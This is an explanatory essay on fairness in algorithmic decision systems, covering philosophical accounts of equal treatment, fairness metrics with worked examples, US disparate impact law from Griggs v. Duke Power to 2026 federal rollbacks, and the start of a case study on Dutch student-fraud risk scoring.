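# When the Same Rule for Everyone Is Unfair: Equal Treatment and Its Limits in AI Decision Systems

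## Treating like cases alike, and how a model does it

Many organisations use statistical models to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from a fraud inspector. Such a model is a uniform rule because it gives the same output for any two people whose recorded facts are the same. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when these decisions are fair to the people they affect. Much of the difficulty arises because a person's record may not describe them fully or accurately.

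Suppose two people apply for the same office job. Both forms show the same qualifications, six years of experience, and fourteen months without work. The employer's model gives each of them a score of 0.41, and the employer interviews only people who score above 0.5. The first applicant spent the fourteen months in treatment for cancer and has recovered. The second walked out of two jobs in a row and could not find another. The form has a box for the length of the gap but not for the reason. The first applicant might complain about being treated the same as the second. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), a paper on monitoring high-risk systems, makes the general point that a model's inputs only represent individuals, and that an input can be unfair because it represents someone inadequately.

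### From records to decisions

The employer in the example starts with records of people it hired in the past, which serve as the training data. Each record contains some inputs (qualifications, years of experience, gaps) and a target, the recorded quantity that the model is meant to predict, such as whether the person stayed for at least a year. During training, software tries many ways of weighting the inputs and keeps the one whose predictions come closest to the recorded target over all the past cases. The result is a function *f* that gives any new record *x* a score *f(x)*. The employer then picks a threshold *t* and interviews the applicants for whom *f(x)* > *t*.

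The score describes a frequency, so a score of 0.7 is accurate if roughly seven in ten of the people who receive it turn out to have the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the score can be accurate in this sense even if a particular person who receives it does not have the outcome. People choose the inputs, the target and the threshold, and training sets only the weights.

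This consistency is valuable because a fixed threshold removes human discretion, which can be uneven across groups. The same encyclopedia entry reports researcher Alex Albright's finding that American judges who were free to depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often on Black defendants than on white ones.

### Which cases are alike?

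The idea that fairness means treating like cases alike goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that quarrels arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. In a just distribution, he argues, the ratio between two people's shares matches the ratio between their merits. Aristotle thought everyone agreed that shares should follow merit but disagreed about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

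In 1982 the American legal scholar Peter Westen turned this problem into an objection to the principle itself. *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), by Steven Burton, sets out Westen's argument before attacking it. On that argument, "people who are alike" must mean people alike in the respect that matters morally. If it meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, since no two people are, and if it meant alike in some respect, everyone would have to get the same, since any two people are. But saying which respect matters already lays down a rule about who should get what. Applying that rule to everyone it covers automatically produces equal treatment, so the principle of equality adds nothing. Westen concluded that the principle was empty and that lawyers should stop using it.

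Burton replied that rules are just as empty as equality. If a statute requires a "signature" on a contract, the word alone does not settle whether initials or a corporate seal will do. To decide, a lawyer asks whether they are relevantly like the clear cases of a signature, which is again a judgement of likeness. If emptiness is a reason to discard equality, it is also a reason to discard rules, and Burton thought this result discredited the method of analysis.

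Burton's reply seems to apply less to a decision model than to a statute, because the model's score follows from the record by arithmetic, without interpretation. But someone still had to judge which cases are alike when choosing the columns of the table. The employer's model treats two applicants as alike if their entries match, and the columns may have been chosen more for ease of collection than for any view about what matters. So every decision model contains an answer to Westen's question, even if nobody argued for it.

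The case of the two applicants also shows the difference between two broad views of equality. Under formal equality, being equal means applying the same rule to everyone, and by that standard the employer has done nothing wrong. Under substantive equality, people's circumstances and what a rule does to them also count, so the reason for the gap and the rule's effect on people who have been ill both matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) draws a related distinction, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, between giving people equal treatment and treating them as equals, with equal concern and respect.

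A decision-maker can satisfy formal equality by treating everyone equally badly. The University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law* mentions this weakness in describing the work of the lawyer Sandra Fredman, who has tried to make the substantive view precise enough for courts to use. Her framework has four aims: to redress disadvantage, counter stigma and stereotyping, give excluded people a voice, and change structures to accommodate difference. India's Supreme Court drew on it when it ruled on permanent commissions for women in the army, where apparently neutral criteria followed the pattern of men's careers.

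Treating everyone the same can also be fair, even when people differ in a relevant way. Airport staff screen every passenger's bag although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people would think it less fair to search only the likelier suspects. People have long disagreed about how much circumstances should count.

### Leaving out the protected trait

Discrimination law generally bars decision-makers from acting on certain traits, including race, sex, age and disability. A simple way to build equal treatment into a model is to delete these protected traits from the data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls this "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as treating two individuals as similar if all their other attributes are identical. The survey calls this notion of similarity too permissive because the other attributes can be highly correlated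 with the deleted ones.

Much of the information about group membership can remain in the data after the group column is deleted. In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 400 people live in the North district and 100 in the South; in group B, 100 live in the North and 400 in the South. In each district, 90% of group A and 70% of group B repaid. The lender deletes the group column, keeps the district and trains a model. Of the 500 borrowers in the North, 430 repaid (360 from group A and 70 from group B), which is 86%. In the South, 74% repaid. With a threshold of 80%, the lender approves everyone from the North and nobody from the South.

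If new applicants resemble the old ones, the lender now approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If it had kept the group column, it would have approved all of group A and none of group B. Deleting the column therefore narrows the gap from 100 percentage points to 60, partly because the lender now refuses the 100 members of group A who live in the South, 90 of whom would have repaid. Of the 400 people from group B it refuses, 280 would also have repaid.

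District here is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Real data contain many proxies, which together can predict the trait far more accurately than district alone. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). In their example, removing a man's sex and whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because the declared preferences of his male friends can reveal it.

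Deleting every proxy is impractical, because most useful inputs carry some information about some protected trait. Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower definition of a proxy. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected trait. The invented district is a proxy under this definition. A real American ZIP code probably isn't, because it also tracks income and wealth, so the definition would leave the best-known proxy for race in use. Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, looks instead at why the correlation exists. She considers a ZIP code a proxy for race because past housing discrimination is part of the reason the two are correlated.

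Leaving out group membership can also do damage when the same entry means different things in different groups, as it did for the two job applicants. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people but doesn't know the minority's culture selects for economics. It may take equal proportions from both groups and still pick less talented people from the minority. A model with access to group membership could avoid this mistake.

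### Individual fairness

This is why Dwork and colleagues propose "awareness" in place of blindness. Their condition, known as individual fairness, makes "treat like cases alike" into an inequality. Let *x* and *y* be two people and let *d(x, y)* be the distance between them, from 0 for people who are the same for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are as different as possible. Let *M(x)* be the chances that the rule gives *x* of each outcome. Then for every pair of people

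*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*,

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. One choice of *D* adds up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halves the sum. Subject to this condition, the decision-maker may choose whichever rule suits its own purposes best, and with this choice of *D* a standard method of optimisation, linear programming, finds that rule.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher describes two university applicants who have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a poorer family. Family wealth should not count, so the distance between the applicants is only about 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The distance between their outcomes is half of (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2, which is twenty times what the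 condition allows.

An ordinary threshold breaks the condition too. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, yet one is certain to be refused and the other is certain to be accepted, so their outcomes lie at distance 1. To avoid such jumps, the rule must give similar applicants similar probabilities of acceptance. Fleisher reports that two other critics, Johnson and Jordan, see this exclusion of thresholds as a flaw in any such principle, since it would also forbid a minimum driving age.

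The method depends on the distance *d*, which Dwork and colleagues would like to capture the truth about who is similar to whom. Where nobody knows the truth, they would accept the best approximation that society can agree on. A regulator might impose *d*, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, but they would not leave the choice to the company that makes the decisions, which they explicitly do not trust. The distance should be public and open to revision. Because it compares people rather than the entries on their forms, it may take group membership into account. In Fleisher's example, a university that sees bias in an admissions test might place a Black applicant with 1250 points close to a white applicant with 1400.

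Fleisher thinks the method is useful but denies that it defines fairness. The first of his four reasons is that a rule can satisfy the condition and still be unfair. A system that advises a university to reject every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does one that raises everyone's estimated risk of reoffending for no reason. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same chances always meets their condition. A defender could answer that fairness is about comparisons between people, and that rejecting everyone wrongs the applicants in some other way. Some philosophers do use the word "fairness" only for comparative complaints. This answer keeps the definition but makes it cover less.

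The argument about prior moral judgements is harder to answer. Fleisher describes two universities whose models both take race into account. At one, the model prefers white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus holds Black students back. At the other, the model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. For each university, someone could construct a distance under which the model treats similar applicants similarly. We can distinguish the two only by judging which uses of race are morally acceptable, and we have to make that judgement before choosing a distance. Westen's objection therefore applies to the formula too.

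The remaining two reasons concern how to obtain a distance. Some researchers propose deriving it from human judges' verdicts about which people are similar. Averaging many verdicts removes random error but not a bias that the judges share. The second reason is that the values at stake may have no common scale. If a choice between two candidates is hard, and stays hard after one improves slightly, the two were not tied, and a single number cannot express how they compare. Fleisher concedes that where a coherent distance exists, the condition is a good way to collect fairness judgements and to catch violations of them. He recommends using it alongside statistical comparisons between groups, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

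### The statistical terms

Those comparisons start from counts. Suppose a lender makes 200 loans without consulting its model, so that it can later compare the model's scores with who defaulted. The model gives only two scores for the risk of default, 0.6 and 0.1, and flags everyone who scores 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 12 | 30 |
| Flagged, repaid | 8 | 20 |
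| Not flagged, defaulted | 8 | 5 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 72 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. It is 20% in group A and 35% in group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome, here those who repaid, whom the model flags. It is 8 out of 80 in group A, or 10%, and 20 out of 65 in group B, or 31%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag. It is 8 out of 20 in group A, or 40%, and 5 out of 35 in group B, or 14%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and it is 60% in both groups. The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness divides false positives by the number of people flagged, which gives 40% for both groups and would hide the difference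 between 10% and 31%.

The usual tests of equal treatment between groups use these quantities. A model has *calibration* if a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. This model is calibrated, since 60% of people with the higher score and 10% of those with the lower score defaulted in each group. *Demographic parity* requires the rule to select every group at the same rate, and the model fails it by flagging 20% of group A and 50% of group B. *Equalized odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which the model also fails. These tests can conflict when the groups' base rates differ.

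None of these fairness criteria is enough alone. Demographic parity, for example, concerns only how many people from each group the rule selects. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who meets it by choosing unqualified members of a minority, then uses their failure to justify not hiring from that minority again.

### Where unfairness can enter

A rule applied uniformly can still be unfair if an input means different things for different people or is less accurate for one group. A former employer's reference is such an input if employers judge a woman unreliable after absences they would excuse in a man.

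Unfairness can also enter through the target, because the recorded quantity a model is trained to predict may not be what the decision-maker cares about. For example, an employer who wants good workers may train a model to predict supervisors' ratings. If those ratings are skewed against a group, a model that predicts them more accurately will also reproduce the skew more faithfully.

The threshold determines how many errors of each kind people will suffer, and the same error can harm one person more than another. A wrong flag does more harm when it leads to jail than when it leads to an offer of help, and bail set too high is harder on a defendant without savings. The philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness may require different thresholds for different groups when errors harm some groups more than others. A strict believer in formal equality would have to reject this.

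How widely a model is used matters, even when its rule stays the same. Suppose a model marks down some loan applicants because of an accident in its training data unrelated to any protected trait. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not in itself a moral problem. But if every lender uses the same model, or separate models share the same faulty data, the applicants marked down cannot borrow anywhere.

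## Duke Power's hiring tests and the American law of disparate impact

In 1971 the United States Supreme Court ruled that an employer can break discrimination law by applying a uniform rule, even one it adopted without intending to discriminate. The rule in that case required a high school diploma and passing scores on two written tests. Under this principle, which American lawyers call disparate impact, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The European counterpart is indirect discrimination. Courts developed disparate impact for diplomas and paper tests, but an employer that uses a model to select candidates has to answer the same questions.

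### The Dan River power station

Thirteen of the 14 Black employees at Duke Power Company's station in Draper, North Carolina, brought the case that the Supreme Court decided in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The station had 95 employees in all. Until July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to the Labor department. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four other departments, where everyone was white.

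In 1955 Duke Power began requiring a high school diploma from anyone starting in a department other than Labor. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it required a diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside Labor. Title VII barred employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In September the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing a test of general intelligence and a test of mechanical comprehension. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

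The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in the company's requirements. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school. The Court of Appeals' reasoning was close to pure formal equality. It noted that the company had applied its requirements fairly to Black and white workers alike, and held that Title VII allowed them because they had no discriminatory purpose. It exempted only the Black workers who had joined Labor before the requirements existed, because white workers who joined other departments at that time had never faced them.

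The Supreme Court reversed the decision without dissent. It did not overturn the finding about intent, but held that good intent does not make a requirement lawful if it holds back a minority and has nothing to do with the job. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". He compared such practices to the fable of the stork and the fox, in which the host serves both animals from a vessel that only one can use.

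Black workers did worse on the requirements because they had received an inferior education in segregated schools. The diploma was therefore a proxy for race in Deborah Hellman's sense, since past discrimination helped produce the correlation between the two. The company could not show that its requirements had any connection with the work. A vice president testified that the company expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce, but nobody had made a meaningful study of whether they would. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma requirement continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the whole white workforce.

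The company also relied on a clause in Title VII that permits "professionally developed" ability tests. The Court accepted a narrower reading by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that a test must fairly measure what the job requires. In the EEOC's view, a test was not justified merely because it came from people who claimed expertise in testing. The same objection would apply to an employer who buys a model from a reputable vendor.

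The ruling did not require Duke Power to hire anyone because of race or to prefer less qualified applicants. Burger wrote that Congress had forbidden discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". Employers could still use tests that measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

### How large a disparity counts

The Court cited figures from outside the power station to show the size of the disparity. The diploma figures come from the 1960 census of North Carolina and cover only men. The test figures come from another case before the EEOC, in which an employer's battery included the same two tests.

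| | White | Black | Ratio | Black rate needed for a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed high school | 34% | 12% | 0.35 | 27.2% |
| Passed the tests | 58% | 6% | 0.10 | 46.4% |

The last two columns apply the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, and they generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. Both of Duke Power's requirements would have failed by a wide margin. The census figures are only a rough guide, though, because they cover all men in the state, including many who had left school decades earlier, rather than the people who applied for jobs.

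The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity, and it can mislead. An employer who accepts 99% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 0.81, despite rejecting women twenty times as often as men. An employer who accepts 3% of men and 2% of women fails with a ratio of 0.67. With small numbers, the result can depend on one person. An employer who interviews five of ten men and three of ten women fails, but would have passed by interviewing one more woman. Courts therefore also consider whether a gap is too large to attribute to chance.

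### Proving a case

A disparity alone is not enough to win a lawsuit. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the mostly non-white workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the company's other jobs went mostly to white people. The Supreme Court reasoned that if this imbalance were enough to make an employer liable, many employers could protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas. It therefore required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

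In the same case, the Supreme Court made it easier for employers to defend their practices. An employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the employer won. Congress reversed this part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of persuasion back on the employer, but it kept the requirement that workers identify a specific practice.

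A claim under the 1991 Act has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

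Congress left the phrases "job related" and "business necessity" undefined, and much of the present dispute is about how much they demand.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. A challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact liability therefore exists only where a statute or regulation provides for it.

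*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) dealt with the danger that employers will respond to disparate impact law by discriminating on purpose. White candidates had done better than others on a promotion exam for New Haven's firefighters, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case, and New Haven had none. The Court added that an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

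*Inclusive Communities* (2015) concerned how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. It told lower courts to require a robust causal link between the policy and the disparity, and to give defendants leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

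### The same steps for a model

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide whom to interview, and a rejected applicant sues. The applicant must first name the practice that causes the disparity. Naming the whole model, with its threshold, is better than naming a single input, because the model's selection rates show the disparity directly and other inputs may act as proxies too. The 1991 Act allows a plaintiff to treat an entire decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis.

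The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how Title VII might apply to selection tools that use AI. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025, but Title VII itself has not changed. Plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have raised the open question of when the vendor of screening software is liable along with the employers who use it.

Next the employer has to justify the model. It is better placed to do this than Duke Power, which had never checked whether its requirements predicted good work, because a model's developer has nearly always checked how well it predicts its target. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can establish "criterion-related validity" by using data to show that the selection procedure predicts important elements of work behaviour. It can also show that the procedure represents the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or that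 it measures a trait that matters for the job.

A strong correlation justifies the model only if the target is a good measure of the work. A model that predicts who stays for a year, for example, may be predicting who can afford childcare. The employer could then present a strong validation study and still not have measured the person for the job, but a plaintiff needs access to the training data to show this. Many employers will probably succeed in justifying their models, so much depends on whether the plaintiff can point to a better one.

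### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose a hypothetical employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 in each group would do the job well. The developer has trained two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed from group A | 60 | 50 |
| of whom would do well | 45 | 38 |
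| Interviewed from group B | 30 | 40 |
| of whom would do well | 25 | 32 |
| Interviewed in total | 90 | 90 |
| of whom would do well | 70 | 70 |
| Ratio of selection rates (B to A) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each model sends the employer 90 people, 70 of them suitable, and each makes 50 mistakes in 200 decisions. The employer has no business reason to prefer Model 1, which fails the four-fifths rule, over Model 2, which narrowly passes it. If the employer insists on Model 1, a plaintiff could offer Model 2 as a less discriminatory alternative.

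Such pairs arise because developers make many choices that hardly affect accuracy, such as which past records to train on, which of several overlapping inputs to keep, and which random numbers to start from. Researchers call the result model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity means a model with a disparate impact will almost always have a less discriminatory alternative. They conclude that the law should require companies that build or use models in employment, housing and credit to make a reasonable search for one. Companies have the data and can easily compare candidate models during development, whereas a plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the model.

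In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer and colleagues examine how to define the term. Their main difficulty is how to compare models without held-out data, meaning records that nobody used to build the models. Someone who knows how all 200 applicants in the invented example turned out could write a "model" that memorises the answers. It would make no mistakes and select 50 people from each group. It would beat both of the developer's models on those records but be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely quantitative definition is enough and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how well a company can search for less discriminatory algorithms, though they consider them weak.

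A milder form of the problem affects honest searches. When a model is right about 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 records will typically be off by about three percentage points by chance. A developer who tries hundreds of models and keeps the one that scores best on those records will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck, so that model needs to be tested on fresh records. If it passes, the developer has good evidence that a less discriminatory model was available. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a better model, perhaps one that uses other inputs. If every candidate predicts the same flawed target, the search will rank them all by the wrong measure.

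### The federal retreat

The federal government began to abandon disparate impact law while researchers were working out how to apply it to models. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. How far an agency can eliminate the liability depends on whether it comes from a statute or only from the agency's own regulations.

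Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers schools, hospitals, transport authorities and others that receive federal money, the ban on disparate impact came only from agency regulations. The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact provisions in December 2025, arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services issued its own repeal rule the same month. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*, that a judge had permanently barred the Environmental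 Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI requirements against Louisiana entities. The repeals have a large effect because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations, so nobody else can enforce an agency's rule once the agency gives it up.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule in April 2026, effective in July, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its regulation on equal credit opportunity. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August because, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it believed that it had no authority to allege unintentional discrimination and that doing so in effect made companies base decisions on race.

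The statute itself imposes liability in employment, so the EEOC can change only its own guidance and enforcement, and it has changed much of both. On 29 June 2026 it voted to withdraw its guidance on voluntary affirmative action (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026). *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes an October vote on the use of criminal records in hiring. The agency also sent a plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though the National Law Review notes that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

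The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces. In December it voted 2–1 to end the yearly report on race, ethnicity and sex that large companies had filed since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). These reports could not prove a case, because they cover only the people a company employs, not those it turned away. But the agency had used them for six decades to decide where to investigate.

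### Does liability for effects cause discrimination?

The government's fullest legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued it on 9 June for the chair of the EEOC. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, so an employer who might have to defend any of its requirements in court has a reason to monitor results by race and adjust its practices to avoid liability. An employer that does this makes decisions because of race, as New Haven did. Because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or push others to do so, the office concludes that the EEOC's approach, which can make an employer liable for effects alone, is unconstitutional.

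It proposes treating disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, so that an employer is liable only when the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood that the employer discriminated on purpose. It does not ask courts to strike down the statute. The proposal is modeled on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

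The office sets three limits on liability, all of which it considers necessary. First, an employer can establish business necessity by showing that its practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and courts should presume that common requirements are related to the job. Second, the plaintiff must prove that the practice, rather than some external factor, caused the disparity. Third, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and be equally effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement stands.

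*Griggs* is hard to fit into this reading. The office's list of requirements that courts should presume to be job-related includes aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements over which Duke Power lost its case. In 1971 the Court made the company show that they had a "manifest relationship" to the job, and did not accept the company's belief that they would improve its workforce as a justification. The office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power was serious, because its jobs were segregated and it introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about the facts, but the Court ruled against the company even though it accepted the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate.

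The limit on causes raises a similar difficulty. The Court held Duke Power responsible for using an unnecessary requirement that turned unequal schooling into unequal jobs, even though the company did not run North Carolina's segregated schools. A court that read the office's wording broadly could instead call inferior schooling an external factor and clear the company. It could excuse most decision models in the same way, since much of the disparity in their outputs begins outside the companies that use them.

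The text of the 1991 Act is also hard to reconcile with a presumption that ordinary requirements are job-related. Congress had just rejected a rule under which the employer needed only to produce evidence of a justification, and the presumption would return much of that advantage to employers. The office answers that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that makes it unconstitutional if another reading is fairly possible. The strength of that answer depends on how serious the constitutional problem is.

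That depends largely on what employers do under the threat of a suit. The office cites judicial opinions and legal scholarship but offers no data on employers' behaviour. Its main example also supports its account only in part. New Haven did discriminate out of fear of liability, but the Supreme Court found that the fear had no strong basis and held the city liable for acting on it. Employers who respond to a disparity with racial preferences therefore already run a legal risk. They can lawfully respond by showing that the test is related to the job. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Ricci*, argued that the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact are complementary, and that an employer with good cause to doubt its test should be free to drop it. The office regards even an unfounded fear as proof that the law's incentives are wrong.

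The disagreement matters for the search for less discriminatory models. The office holds that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. In the invented example, replacing Model 1 with Model 2 means that ten fewer people from group A get interviews. If the groups are racial and the employer makes the change to alter the ratio, someone in group A could sue. Yet the office also says that refusing an equally good alternative with less disparity supports an inference of discrimination. An employer who knows about both models therefore seems to face a legal risk whichever it chooses. The passage in *Ricci* about designing a test before using it may offer a way to avoid this risk, since a developer who compares models before scoring any applicants has taken no result away from anyone. No Supreme Court ruling has settled whether that is enough.

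Disputes over school admissions may help settle the question. In February 2026 a federal appeals court considered a Philadelphia policy that favoured applicants from certain ZIP codes for places at selective high schools. Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race* explains that the court held a jury or judge could find the neutral preference an unlawful proxy for race, because there was evidence of both a racial purpose and a racial effect.

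On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case from Montgomery County, Maryland (Supreme Court, 2026). *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes the county's lottery for places at four selective schools. Pupils from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter the lottery. A parents' group says the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian Americans were still not underrepresented compared with the pool of applicants. The Court will consider whether a group challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that it is underrepresented in this way. If this isn't required, people who lose out when an organisation adopts a less discriminatory model could find it easier to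 sue, even if their group as a whole still does better than others.

### The law that remains

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Title VII still contains the three-step test that Congress wrote in 1991, and the Supreme Court has not overruled *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*. The employment law firm Littler advises companies that disparate impact claims remain available under federal and state law. Workers can bring these suits themselves after filing a charge with the EEOC, even if the agency does not pursue the claim. Older workers can also bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as the Supreme Court held in 2005. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age claims, because the Constitution treats age distinctions far less strictly than racial ones.

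Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Colorado will require employers to report workforce data to the state from July 2027, and Littler notes that this duty applies even if the federal reporting requirement ends.

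Private plaintiffs will have to do more of the work the EEOC used to do. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a model made the decision, let alone how it scored other people, and must sue before a court will order the employer to hand over the data.

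## Dutch fraud checks on students and welfare applicants

Governments use risk scores to decide whom to check for fraud. A check is not a penalty, but if inspectors visit one group more often, they will also accuse more of its members, rightly or wrongly. This happened between 2012 and 2023 to Dutch students with family roots outside Europe, although the score used to select students for checks did not take origin into account. During the same period, Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model for welfare applications and abandoned it after a live pilot.

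### How DUO scored students

Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students register at another address and go on living at home. To find them, DUO gave every recipient a score between 0 and 180. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set out the formula:

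*score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)*

*R₁* is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. *R₂* comes from a table based on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, and is higher for younger students and shorter distances. *R₃* adds at most 30 points, depending on the student's age in two official registers and how long the student has lived away. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

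A student of 21 who lives 3 kilometres from her parents and gets no points from *R₃* has an *R₂* of 65. If she is in lower vocational education, she scores 1.2 × 65 = 78, which is high risk. At university she would score 52, which is medium risk. The vocational student would score 24 if she lived 30 kilometres away, and 54 if she were 30 years old and still lived 3 kilometres away.

Age is the only protected trait among these inputs. DUO had a plausible reason to look at distance, since someone who rents a room near their parents may well still be living at home. It is less obvious why a vocational student should be more suspect than a university student. DUO had not based the points on validated research.

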